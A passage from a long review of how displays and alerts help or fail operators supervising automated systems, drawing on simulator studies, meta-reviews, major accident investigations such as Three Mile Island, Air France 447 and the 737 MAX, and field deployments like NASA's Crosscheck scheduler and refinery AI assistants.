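Another difference is that the crews operated the plant in the component experiments but mostly watched during the start-up, like the monitors Bainbridge described. A display about the software may not replace the knowledge that people gain by operating the plant. This could explain why the start-up displays did not help, but not why detection got worse with them, since the crews mostly watched whether or not they had the displays.

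Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to software that acts as an agent. Their experiments changed the type of automation and the placement of the information together, so they can't show which made the difference. Researchers could separate the two by repeating the start-up with the software's current step shown beside the valve or pump it is operating.

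### Ecological displays before the first alarm

Ecological interface design directs the operator's attention to the plant instead of the software. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested it with six licensed crews from a boiling water reactor in a simulator of the same kind of plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The results cover only the turbine operators because the researchers had designed ecological displays only for the turbine side.

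The study compared three sets of displays. The traditional set was a computerised version of the plant's original wall panels. The advanced set kept the traditional set's diagrams and added some graphics and small trend graphs. The third set was ecological. All three had the same alarm displays.

In three of the six scenarios, operators could resolve the fault by following plant procedures. In the other three, the fault was unfamiliar and the procedures did not cover it. The researchers scored the period before the first alarm separately from the rest of the run. Experts had worked out good solutions in advance, and during each run an expert awarded the operators up to three points for each part of the solution.

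The ecological displays had a marked advantage in one of the four combinations, monitoring for an unfamiliar fault before the first alarm. They made no difference after the alarm or when procedures covered the fault. The displays therefore helped at the stage when operators have no alarm to warn them and can detect trouble only from the plant's readings.

This result only partly matches the theory. Lau and colleagues had expected the displays to help most when operators had to solve a problem without a procedure, which should include the period after the alarm. But the displays appear to have helped operators notice an unfamiliar fault, not deal with it. Noticing a fault earlier could still give them more time to find a solution.

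The evidence is also thin, with only six runs for each combination of display and type of fault if each crew ran each scenario once. With four combinations to test, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is about 19% if the tests are independent. The result is more credible because the advantage appeared with unfamiliar faults, as the theory predicted. However, the expert who awarded the points could presumably see which displays the operators were using, which may have influenced the scores.

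Lau and colleagues also describe an earlier test by Jamieson, again with professional operators, in a full-scope petrochemical simulator. The results supported many of the findings from simpler laboratory studies. Two of the earlier studies on power generation had used university students.

### Ship navigators and a collision-avoidance system

An officer on a ship's bridge may have less time to understand a display than a nuclear operator, who can often take minutes. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret the output of a system that steers a ship clear of other vessels and shallow water. The navigators worked through 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning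 and input data.

Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their workload. They took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic generally lowered their awareness, raised their workload and slowed them down, whatever the display showed. However, transparency cancelled the effect of complex traffic on comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

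At least part of the improvement in comprehension was a better understanding of the system's own reasoning. That understanding is useful to an officer deciding whether to override the system, but displaying the reasoning should improve it almost by definition. Navigators could score better on this part of comprehension without knowing any more about the surrounding ships.

The extra reading time matters more when the ship must turn soon. An operator with five minutes left on the countdown in Porathe's proposed window could read the reasons and still have time to choose another route, but with 20 seconds left she might not finish reading. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care when applying transparency to time-critical tasks.

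Displaying the input data could also help navigators notice what the system has missed. If the system has failed to detect a fishing boat, the boat should be missing from the displayed inputs, and a navigator who can see it through the window or on radar might notice the omission. To test this, researchers would need to present traffic situations in which the system had missed a vessel and measure whether navigators overrode the system.

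### Army pilots on a desktop task

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025) describes a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory test with 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Unlike the navigators, who dealt with familiar ship traffic, the pilots were given an artificial task. On a desktop computer, they had to respond to warning lights, follow radio instructions, keep a moving circle on a target and balance the fuel in two tanks, all at once.

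Software estimated the pilot's workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the software suggested automating one of the tasks or automated it without asking. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the software suggested returning a task to the pilot or returned it without asking. In half of the ten-minute sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the limits, and let the pilot adjust how the software made its decisions. In the other sessions, the pilot saw only a set of switches.

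The report's summary concludes that the extra panel increased workload, made multitasking and monitoring worse, and reduced comprehension and projection. It recommends hiding such information by default. But the averages in the report mostly point the other way:

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Monitoring of warning lights (0–100) | 65.2 | 67.5 |
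| Workload on the NASA-TLX (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Comprehension questions (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection questions (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The differences in multitasking, monitoring, comprehension and projection are statistically significant, but the difference in rated workload is not. By these figures, the panel improved multitasking, monitoring and projection and harmed only comprehension. The researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores before combining them with the workload ratings, which may explain the contradiction. Better performance then appears as a lower number, which is easy to misread as a decline. Until the researchers resolve the discrepancy, the study doesn't support hiding the information.

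The loss of comprehension occurred mainly when the software took over tasks without the pilots' approval. In those sessions, the average score fell from 0.70 without the panel to 0.57 with it. When pilots could accept or refuse each change, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. One comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round. A pilot who had operated the switches herself would find that easier to answer, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that choosing gave her a deeper understanding of the system.

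The projection questions have a similar limitation. One was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which has little to do with flying. The researchers also held the automation's performance at about 80% on most tasks in every session, and did not test whether pilots caught a particular failure. The study therefore was not realistic enough for the participants' professional experience to count. Vogl and colleagues call for tests in better simulators and in real aircraft.

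### What the reviews found

Because individual studies are small and their tasks differ, researchers have looked for patterns across them. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues began with 1,575 papers from databases and ended with 17 that met its criteria. All 17 were peer-reviewed and published between 2000 and the start of 2021. About half of the studies had a military setting.

Twelve of the 17 studies used people without expertise in the task. Four used experts, but two of those studied car drivers, so only the nuclear experiments and a study of airline pilots involved trained professional operators. The studies had between ten and 176 participants each.

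The reviewers sorted the studies by what the participants had to do. In six, people accepted, rejected or chose between proposals from the software. In five, they supervised it and could intervene. In the last six, they only watched. The reviewers found promising effects on awareness and performance, without added workload, when people judged proposals or supervised. They found less evidence of a benefit when people only watched.

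*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Information about the software's reasons generally improved performance, but adding more information sometimes made it worse. This agrees with the RoboLeader result, where adding the age of a report undid much of the benefit of giving the reason. The 2020 report by Skraaning and colleagues for Idaho National Laboratory tallied tests of the SAT model, the three-level US Army scheme that many of these displays follow.

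| Outcome | Bhaskara | Skraaning and colleagues | van de Merwe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reasons helped, but more information sometimes harmed | Sometimes as predicted, but not consistently across levels | Mixed, with an overall trend towards improvement |
| Situation awareness | One study measured it and found an improvement, except when the display added uncertainty | Few results, and weak effects | Better or no effect in the nine studies that measured it |
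| Workload | No apparent effect | No clear effect, or an effect on only part of the rating | Higher in two studies, otherwise unchanged or lower |
| Trust | Inconsistent | Sometimes compelling, sometimes limited to part of the data | Not reviewed |

Studies of the model report surprisingly little improvement in situation awareness, the idea it is built on. Skraaning and colleagues list three publications on the model that report no awareness results. An experiment by Guznov and colleagues measured awareness and found no effect. One by Selkowitz and colleagues found some of the predicted improvements, which Skraaning and colleagues describe as small but list as 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 means the display explains all the variation in the scores. Effects of that size would be very large, so the intended figures were probably 0.06 to 0.07.

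Bhaskara describes contradictory effects of displaying a system's uncertainty. In one experiment, people trusted the software more only when it showed its uncertainty. In another, people trusted it more when it gave reasons, but adding uncertainty did not increase trust further. Showing uncertainty also made one system seem easier to use and another seem harder. Differences in design could explain these results, since one display might show uncertainty as a light red border and another as text.

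Skraaning and colleagues think it is too early to treat the SAT model as validated. They also recommend including a baseline condition to help show what the information adds. The tally covers only military tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson, who co-wrote it, had reason from their own nuclear experiments to doubt that transparency always helps with software agents.

The workload results are more consistent, but they depend partly on interpretation. In one of the two studies where workload rose, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical demand, although participants only had more text to read. The researchers suggested that people had counted the extra reading as physical work. In the other study, the sign of higher workload was that people looked at the display for longer. They may have found it hard to understand, or it may have had more worth reading.

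The three reviews overlap, so they are not independent confirmations, and adding up their publications would count some experiments more than once. Bhaskara's review and the Idaho tally cover many of the same experiments, and several publications in the tally summarise others. Van de Merwe and colleagues also found eight studies based on the SAT model.

None of the three reviews calculates an average effect. Van de Merwe and colleagues mark each result as an increase, a decrease or no effect, so a study with 176 people can count the same as one with ten. A small study that misses a real benefit is recorded as "no effect", which makes the benefits look less common than they are. But their search left out technical reports, and journals may be less likely to publish experiments that found no effect, which would make the benefits look more common. The tally doesn't show which of these errors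 is larger.

The reviews also pool interfaces that work differently. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that extra information improved performance only when the system also recommended a decision. A review that combines displays with and without recommendations could therefore report a modest average benefit that matches neither kind.

### Why an average can miss a rare failure

Operators most need help when the automation is wrong, but the reviews give little information about those cases. The clearest evidence comes from a study in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, in which greater transparency led people to accept more correct proposals and reject more incorrect ones. A similar study found more correct responses to proposed plans. These results suggest that people were judging the plans better rather than just agreeing more often. In six of the 17 studies, however,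 participants could only watch, so they could not act on any errors they noticed.

The Idaho tally lists task performance as a single outcome, and Bhaskara's conclusions also concern overall performance. Any improvement they report could therefore hide a drop in the number of errors operators catch, as in the earlier drone-report example.

Average response times have the same weakness. Suppose a display saves five seconds on each of 99 routine events but delays the operator by five minutes on the hundredth, because it expresses high confidence in a plan based on a faulty sensor. The display still saves about two seconds per event on average. If the hundredth event could destroy the plant, that average can't establish whether the display is safe.

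Pooling studies can add another layer of averaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a meta-analysis combines ten studies of equal size. Eight test people while the automation works and find that a transparent display improves performance by 0.4 standard deviations. The other two test a failure that the software does not detect and find that the display makes performance worse by 0.5. The pooled result is:

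(8 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.22

The studies behind this figure would support the conclusion that the display helps in normal operation but does harm when the automation fails silently. A designer who saw only the figure would instead think that transparency gives a modest benefit.

An average can also hide a benefit. If Lau and colleagues had combined their four situations into one score, the advantage of the ecological displays would have shrunk to about a quarter of its size, and six crews would probably have been too few to detect it. They found the advantage because they had decided in advance to score unfamiliar faults and the time before the first alarm separately.

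Rare failures are difficult to study. If software is right in 999 cases out of 1,000 and an operator judges 20 cases in a session, she has a 2% chance of seeing an error. Experimenters therefore add errors, as Wright and colleagues did when they made a third of RoboLeader's suggestions wrong. But people who see an error every few minutes learn to expect errors, so a display that works well for them may do little for an operator who has not seen a failure in two years.

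Researchers can preserve the surprise by letting the automation fail only once per operator, near the end of a long session, but they then get only one useful result from each person. If 40% of operators catch the failure with an ordinary display and 60% with a better one, a study would need about 97 operators in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual standard. That total of 194 is more than took part in the largest study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, and far more than the six crews that Lau and colleagues could recruit.

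Pooled reviews could help here if they combined only the results from failures. Ten simulator studies that each gave 20 operators one unannounced failure would supply about enough results for this comparison, if the displays and failures were similar. Each study would have to report separately how often operators caught the failure and how well they performed the rest of the time.

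## What accident investigations show

Accidents supply something that simulator studies can rarely stage, a failure that professionals did not expect on equipment they used every day. Investigators can often reconstruct to the second what the equipment recorded and what people said to each other. In six well-known cases, the interface left the operators without an answer they needed:

| Case | What the operators had | What was true | Question left open |
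|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A light that reflected the command to close a valve | The valve had stuck open | What is the valve doing? |
| North American blackout, 2003 | No new alarms | The alarm software had stopped | Is nothing wrong, or are the alarms dead? |
| Air France 447, 2009 | A stall warning that stopped | The aircraft was still stalled | Has the danger passed, or has the warning lost its data? |
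| Uber crash in Tempe, 2018 | No alert | The software had been tracking someone for over five seconds | Is there anything ahead that the car may not handle? |
| Marshall pipeline rupture, 2010 | Leak alarms | The pipe had burst | Why is the alarm sounding? |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | An aircraft that kept pushing its nose down | Software was acting on a faulty sensor | Why is the aircraft doing this? |

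### A light that showed the command

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure, but it stuck open after the pressure had fallen, and coolant escaped through it. The valve's light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. *Report Of The President's Commission* (1979) found that the light's limited information contributed to the confusion during the accident.

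The plant had added the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, but the light could not show that the valve was stuck.

Operators could in principle have worked out the valve's position from other instruments. BTW Media, a technology news site, lists these signs: hotter pipes downstream of the valve, rising radiation in the reactor building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. But no instrument combined them into a direct reading of the valve's position or of how much coolant was left. The leak went on for about two hours and 22 minutes, until operators closed a second valve further along the pipe.

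Operators could have used that second valve to stop the leak much sooner, so an accurate light would probably have shortened the accident. It would have shown them which valve had failed without their having to interpret four other readings. But it might not have corrected their other mistakes. They cut back the emergency flow of water to the reactor, and they had never been specifically trained in the dangers of saturation, the point at which coolant is hot enough to boil at its current pressure. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that poor training had left staff unprepared, and that their errors turned what should have been a minor incident into a major accident.

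### An alarm system that failed without an alarm

FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, relied on software to alert its control room to changes on its part of the grid. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the software stalled while processing an alarm. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* traces what followed:

| Time | Event | What reached the control room |
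|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives | Nothing about the failure |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line disconnects and reconnects | No alarm; a neighbouring utility phones at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and a backup takes over the stalled software | Nothing; an IT engineer gets an automatic page |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too | Nothing; IT gets another page |
| 15:05 | A first major line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
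| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | IT staff do not check with the operators |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:41 | A third major line does the same | No alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that the alarms are not working | |

Almost an hour and a half passed between the last valid alarm and that conversation. One operator's log has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but investigators could not tell whether he wrote it then or added it later. Nothing indicates that he mentioned the problem to colleagues at the time.

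The failure was silent only to the operators. The servers automatically paged IT staff, who should have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms, but they did not tell the operators. After the restart, IT staff relied on diagnostics that showed every expected program running, although the alarm software was still frozen. Asking an operator whether alarms were arriving would have tested the whole path from the grid to the screen.

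The control room also had visible signs of trouble. Paper charts kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurement. Investigators found no indication that any operator noticed. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. Neither sign clearly showed that the alarms had failed, because a flat line can also mean a steady grid and a slow screen can also mean a busy computer.

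A message that the alarms had failed would have helped, because the rest of the system was still collecting valid data. Operators could have checked the screens by hand, although the task force notes that it would have been difficult to find the most relevant ones quickly. The first of the three lines failed 51 minutes after the alarms did. By the time operators knew about the alarms, they had fewer options. They and IT staff considered restarting the whole system but decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left them with even less information while it ran.

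In a phone call at 14:32, the neighbouring utility reported a line failure, and an operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. The task force counts this among the missed clues, but the line had reconnected by then, so checking its current status would have shown it working. The useful clue was that the operator's own system had no alarm or log entry for an event the other utility had seen. To notice that, he would have had to look for a missing record.

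The three lines failed because trees had grown too close to them, not because the alarms were dead. The lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated load when they touched the trees. After a power station unit shut down at 13:31, FirstEnergy did not study whether its grid could survive another loss. MISO, the regional body that was supposed to oversee the grid, received signals about the open circuit breakers, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to and missed the alarms.

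NERC, the electricity industry's reliability body, attributes the blackout in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, rather than to events such as "the alarm processor failed". The software failure still fits this account, because running a control room whose alarm system could fail without notifying its operators was itself an organisational decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider collapse by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, but operators would have needed to know how bad conditions were to choose to do that.

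### A warning that stopped while the danger continued

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose to reduce this angle, called the angle of attack. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The copilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

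The aircraft's computers had detected that the measured airspeeds disagreed, but from the start they displayed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of some automatic protections, and not the cause. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, found in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that no message clearly identified the airspeed fault. One copilot worked it out anyway and said "we've lost the speeds" 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. A message naming the fault might still have helped by pointing them to that procedure.

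The stall warning's misleading silence came later, when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings that the warning depends on. The designers had not given the warning a separate state for "no valid data", so it stopped.

The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds as the aircraft slowed and began to fall. It stopped while the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice, he reacted by raising the nose, which made the readings invalid and silenced the warning. A pilot who relied on this warning to judge his actions would have concluded that lowering the nose, the correct action, was wrong.

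The timing doesn't support treating the intermittent warning as the main cause of the crash. The warning's intermittence does not explain why the aircraft stalled, and the BEA considered that by the time it began, it was doubtless already too late to recover. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit at about that moment, and the on-and-off warning probably made the situation harder for him to understand.

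The more important question is why nobody responded during the 54 seconds when the warning was working. Neither copilot mentioned it. The BEA suggests several reasons:

- Two very brief stall warnings just after the autopilot disconnected may have seemed false.
- Another alert tone had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, so the crew may not have picked out the stall warning.
- No visual display confirmed the stall, because the aircraft had stopped showing its minimum speeds.
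- The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared several times. When the continuous warning began, it was directing him to raise the nose.
- The copilot may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since he later said so and tried to extend the speed brakes.

The flight director is a clear example of how an interface can mislead. When its bars reappeared, it had switched to a different mode, and only a small indicator elsewhere on the display showed the change. Because the bars vanished when their data were bad, their return seemed to mean that the guidance was now valid.

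Training and teamwork also contributed. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or handling unreliable airspeed there. The captain had left to rest without clearly appointing one of them to take his place, and the two did not share their intentions as the situation worsened.

### An alert the software held back

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car driven by Uber's experimental software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away.

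The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* shows that in the seconds before the crash, the software classified the pedestrian first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched several times between the two before settling on a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane, and never predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

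The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then hold back emergency braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. During that second, the software would check the hazard or the driver would take over. If firm braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software would sound a warning and slow the car gently. This design allowed a warning no earlier than about 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was less than four metres away. The driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

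Uber had in effect set the threshold for alerting the driver so high that the absence of an alert was almost no evidence that the road was clear. The constant reclassification was a sign that the software had not identified what was ahead. An alert triggered by reclassification could have sounded several seconds earlier, though the same rule might also have produced many alerts for harmless objects.

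A visual display would probably not have been enough, because the driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her distraction as the probable cause.

The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, rarely checking recordings of its drivers and doing too little to counter the complacency that comes with watching automation. Uber had removed the second person who used to ride in each test car. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs.

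A better alert is therefore only one of several changes that might have saved her. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving, put a second person back in the car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. Automatic braking has an advantage over any alert in a case like this because it works even if the driver doesn't look up.

### Software the pilots had not been told about

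The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a clear case of operators who could not tell why a system was acting. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too far. To make it handle like older 737s, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor's angle-of-attack reading was too high.

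In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had assumed MCAS would work reliably in the background, an extreme case of seeing-through design, and had left it out of the flight manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Skraaning and colleagues describe the pilots as fighting an automatic system they could not understand.

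Regulatory concerns, as well as technical misjudgement, led to the secrecy. Boeing's meeting minutes, which a US congressional committee published, record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The company had also considered a light to tell pilots that MCAS had failed, but later combined it with the failure light for a related system. A failure light would not have shown when MCAS was active.

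Telling pilots that MCAS existed was not enough. By some accounts that Skraaning and colleagues cite, Boeing informed pilots about it after the Lion Air crash, so they would have known something about it by the time of the Ethiopian crash more than four months later. But a pilot can know that a function exists without knowing that it is acting now, or that it is responding to a false reading. An answer to "why is the nose going down?" would have to name the function and the sensor at that moment, and the pilots would still need enough time and physical control to act on it.

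Remedies other than better information were also possible. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that the hidden design might have been safe if MCAS had required consistent readings from several sensors, if airlines had maintained the sensors better, and if the cockpit had not overloaded pilots and obscured the problem. They treat the crashes as a warning against using seeing-through design in the wrong place, not as proof that it always fails.

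### An alarm with the wrong explanation

The pipeline controllers at Enbridge had the opposite problem. They received alerts but worked out the cause themselves, and got it wrong. On 25 July 2010, one of the company's oil pipelines burst near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. Staff attributed the leak alarms to column separation, a gap of vapour that forms in a pipeline when the pressure drops. They restarted the pumps twice, which forced more oil out through the break. They recognised the leak only after a call from outside the company, about 17 hours after the pipeline burst.

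Column separation was a reasonable first guess, since it can occur after a shutdown and produce some of the same readings as a leak. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supposed gap is 300 cubic metres and the pumps put in 600 cubic metres an hour more than comes out at the far end. The gap should fill and the pressure recover within half an hour, and if neither happens, the oil is going somewhere else.

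An interface could have calculated that deadline and marked it as overdue. This would have given staff a reason to abandon their explanation, whereas each repeated alarm seemed to fit it. But an alarm that listed column separation as the likely cause could have made things worse. Poor training and teamwork in the control room also helped the mistake persist. A better alarm would have reduced the spill but not prevented the rupture, because corrosion and cracking had weakened the pipe.

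### How far one accident can prove a point

Investigators usually examine a display because something has gone wrong, so they see its failures and not the many occasions when people coped with it. If nine in ten plants had indicator lights that showed only the command sent to a valve, not the valve's actual position, about nine in ten accidents would happen at those plants even if the lights made no difference. To find out whether the lights matter, researchers would need to compare accident rates at plants with and without them, or how often operators with each kind of light recover from a stuck valve.

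Unusually, the BEA's Air France investigation compared the accident with 13 other Airbus A330 and A340 flights on which the airspeed readings had failed in cruise. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Yet four of the crews did not correctly identify the problem, and the BEA found no sign that any crew had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Poor diagnosis was therefore common but usually harmless, and most crews survived it by making only modest changes to the aircraft's path.

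This comparison shows that the missing message was not enough to cause a crash, but not that it was unimportant. Even if the 13 flights were a random sample, their safe outcomes would be compatible with a loss of control in up to about one in five such events. The flights may also not represent the rest, because they were the ones for which airlines could supply enough data.

Another flight suggests that crews could use the stall warning when they believed it. In 2003, pilots of a Brazilian A330 raised the nose sharply after ice blocked at least two of its airspeed probes. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose down firmly. Their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. But the BEA reviewed 17 similar events and found that many crews had tended to think the warning did not fit the situation. The French crew were therefore not alone in failing to respond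 to the first brief warnings, and the BEA expected that other crews might do the same.

Hindsight also makes accidents harder to interpret, because investigators know which signals mattered. On the Air France flight, those signals were mixed with many messages about lesser faults. Recorders also capture what people said and did, but not what they noticed. The BEA established that the stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, but could only infer whether the copilots failed to hear it, heard it and disbelieved it, or mistook it for a sign of something else. Those possibilities call for different remedies. A visual warning might help a pilot who did not hear the sound, while one who disbelieved it might need an angle-of-attack display, which the BEA asked regulators to consider requiring.

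Claims that a better answer would have prevented an accident are most convincing when the answer would have come early and pointed to something operators could do. The case is stronger for Three Mile Island and the blackout than for the others, because operators at Three Mile Island could have closed a valve and those in the blackout had most of an hour to check the grid by hand. On the Air France flight, a stall warning that kept sounding would have come too late, and a message about airspeed at the outset would have given the crew less than a minute to act.

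Courts have disagreed about what caused the Air France crash, even though they had the flight recorders' data. In April 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter, finding that they had made some errors but that there was "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the judges held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum €225,000. Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case.

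The appeal court's wording is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account, which also gives weight to the pilots' actions, the design of the warnings, and regulators' handling of earlier incidents. But the BEA investigates to improve safety, not to assign blame, so a cause in its report is not necessarily a legal cause. Designers can act on its findings about the stall warning without waiting for the courts, because a warning that stops when a pilot does the wrong thing is a defect whether or not it caused this crash.

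## Systems in use, operators' accounts and legal requirements

Accident reports describe how interfaces performed when something went wrong. Companies and agencies publish much less about routine operation, so most of what is known about systems in service comes from their developers, a few field observations and interviews.

### Why an activity is missing from a Mars rover's schedule

Science planners for NASA's Perseverance rover give scheduling software a list of mandatory activities, such as drilling a rock or taking photographs. If the software leaves one out, the planners need to know why. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built a tool called Crosscheck to help them find out. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes how Crosscheck finds the reason.

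The scheduler places activities one at a time, in order of priority, and never moves one it has placed. An activity can therefore fail because a more important one has taken the time or equipment it needed. To find the obstacle, Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with the missing activity and only the top half of the priority list. If the activity still fails, the obstacle is in that half. If it fits, the obstacle is further down. Crosscheck keeps halving the range until one activity remains. For a list of 64 activities this takes six runs, while adding activities one by one could take dozens.

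Crosscheck then works out which constraints clash at that step. Suppose a photograph must start between 10:00 and 11:00 but must wait until the rover's arm has cleaned the rock, and the arm will not finish until 11:30. The photograph could meet either constraint alone, but no start time meets both. Crosscheck checks each constraint by itself, then every pair, then every group of three, until it finds the smallest set that leaves no possible time. In realistic plans, that set has never contained more than three constraints. Crosscheck names the clash in a note to the planner, who can let the photograph start later or move the cleaning earlier.

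An energy shortage usually has no single cause, so Crosscheck lists every activity before a chosen moment in order of the energy it used. In one example, the two largest users are heaters that warm the rover's drive system and arm before they move, which a planner thinking about science activities might not suspect. The list can mislead because it includes activities from before the battery was last full, and moving those would not help.

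The developers held weekly sessions in which planners made plans, ran the scheduler and diagnosed its failures. They report that feedback was positive and that planners could usually tell from the notes alone what to change. But some terms were unfamiliar, and planners needed to know that the scheduler works in order of priority, so new users would need more training. The paper predates the rover's landing in February 2021, so it describes preparation for the mission. It gives no error rates and no comparison with planners who worked without the tool.

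Crosscheck still has an advantage over most of the explanations in the laboratory experiments, because planners can test its answers. If the note lists the start time as the cause, the planner can change the start time and run the scheduler again. An operator deciding whether to shut down a pump can't try both options and compare the results.

Rerunning the scheduler doesn't reveal errors in the planners' figures. On an earlier Mars mission, activities on average finished 28% sooner than predicted. If a planner allows too long for the cleaning, Crosscheck will correctly report that the photograph clashes with it, although on Mars there might have been time for both.

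### Assistants in refinery control rooms

Honeywell, which makes industrial control systems, has released a control-room assistant called Experion Operations Assistant. One pilot was at a TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products. When steam pressure dips there, a compressor can shut down and stop the unit. The assistant is meant to forecast these dips so operators have time to cut off steam to less important equipment.

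Publications about the pilots give several figures for the length of the warning:

| Source | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Honeywell, November 2025 | Five potential events forecast, on average 12 minutes before an alarm |
| Automation World, April 2026 | Predictions on average 5 to 10 minutes before alarms, in pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies |
| Control Global, 2026 | Pressure dips predicted 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and operators acted on at least two alerts |

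The first row comes from Honeywell's own announcement (2025) and the second from Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). The third comes from Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), which reports a talk by Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at the refinery. The figures probably differ because they cover different sites, periods and versions of the model.

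None of these publications gives the number of false predictions or missed dips. Five correct forecasts out of six warnings would be impressive, but if the assistant had given 100 warnings, operators would have learned to ignore it. If the pressure dipped 25 times in the same period, the assistant missed 20 of those dips.

Klein's accuracy figures don't provide the missing information. He said that accuracy for steam disturbances "increased by 85%", which could mean that it rose to 85% or that it nearly doubled. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare events, because a model that never issued a warning could still score highly.

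The refinery's experience with two other models supports this caution. Both reached about 75% accuracy. The refinery dropped the one that predicted how full the coke drums were, because the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions outside the model. Klein was more positive about the other, which predicts when the heater tubes need cleaning and closely matched what operators observed. Control Global's earlier article *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reported that the pilot had by then tested this model on only one cleaning.

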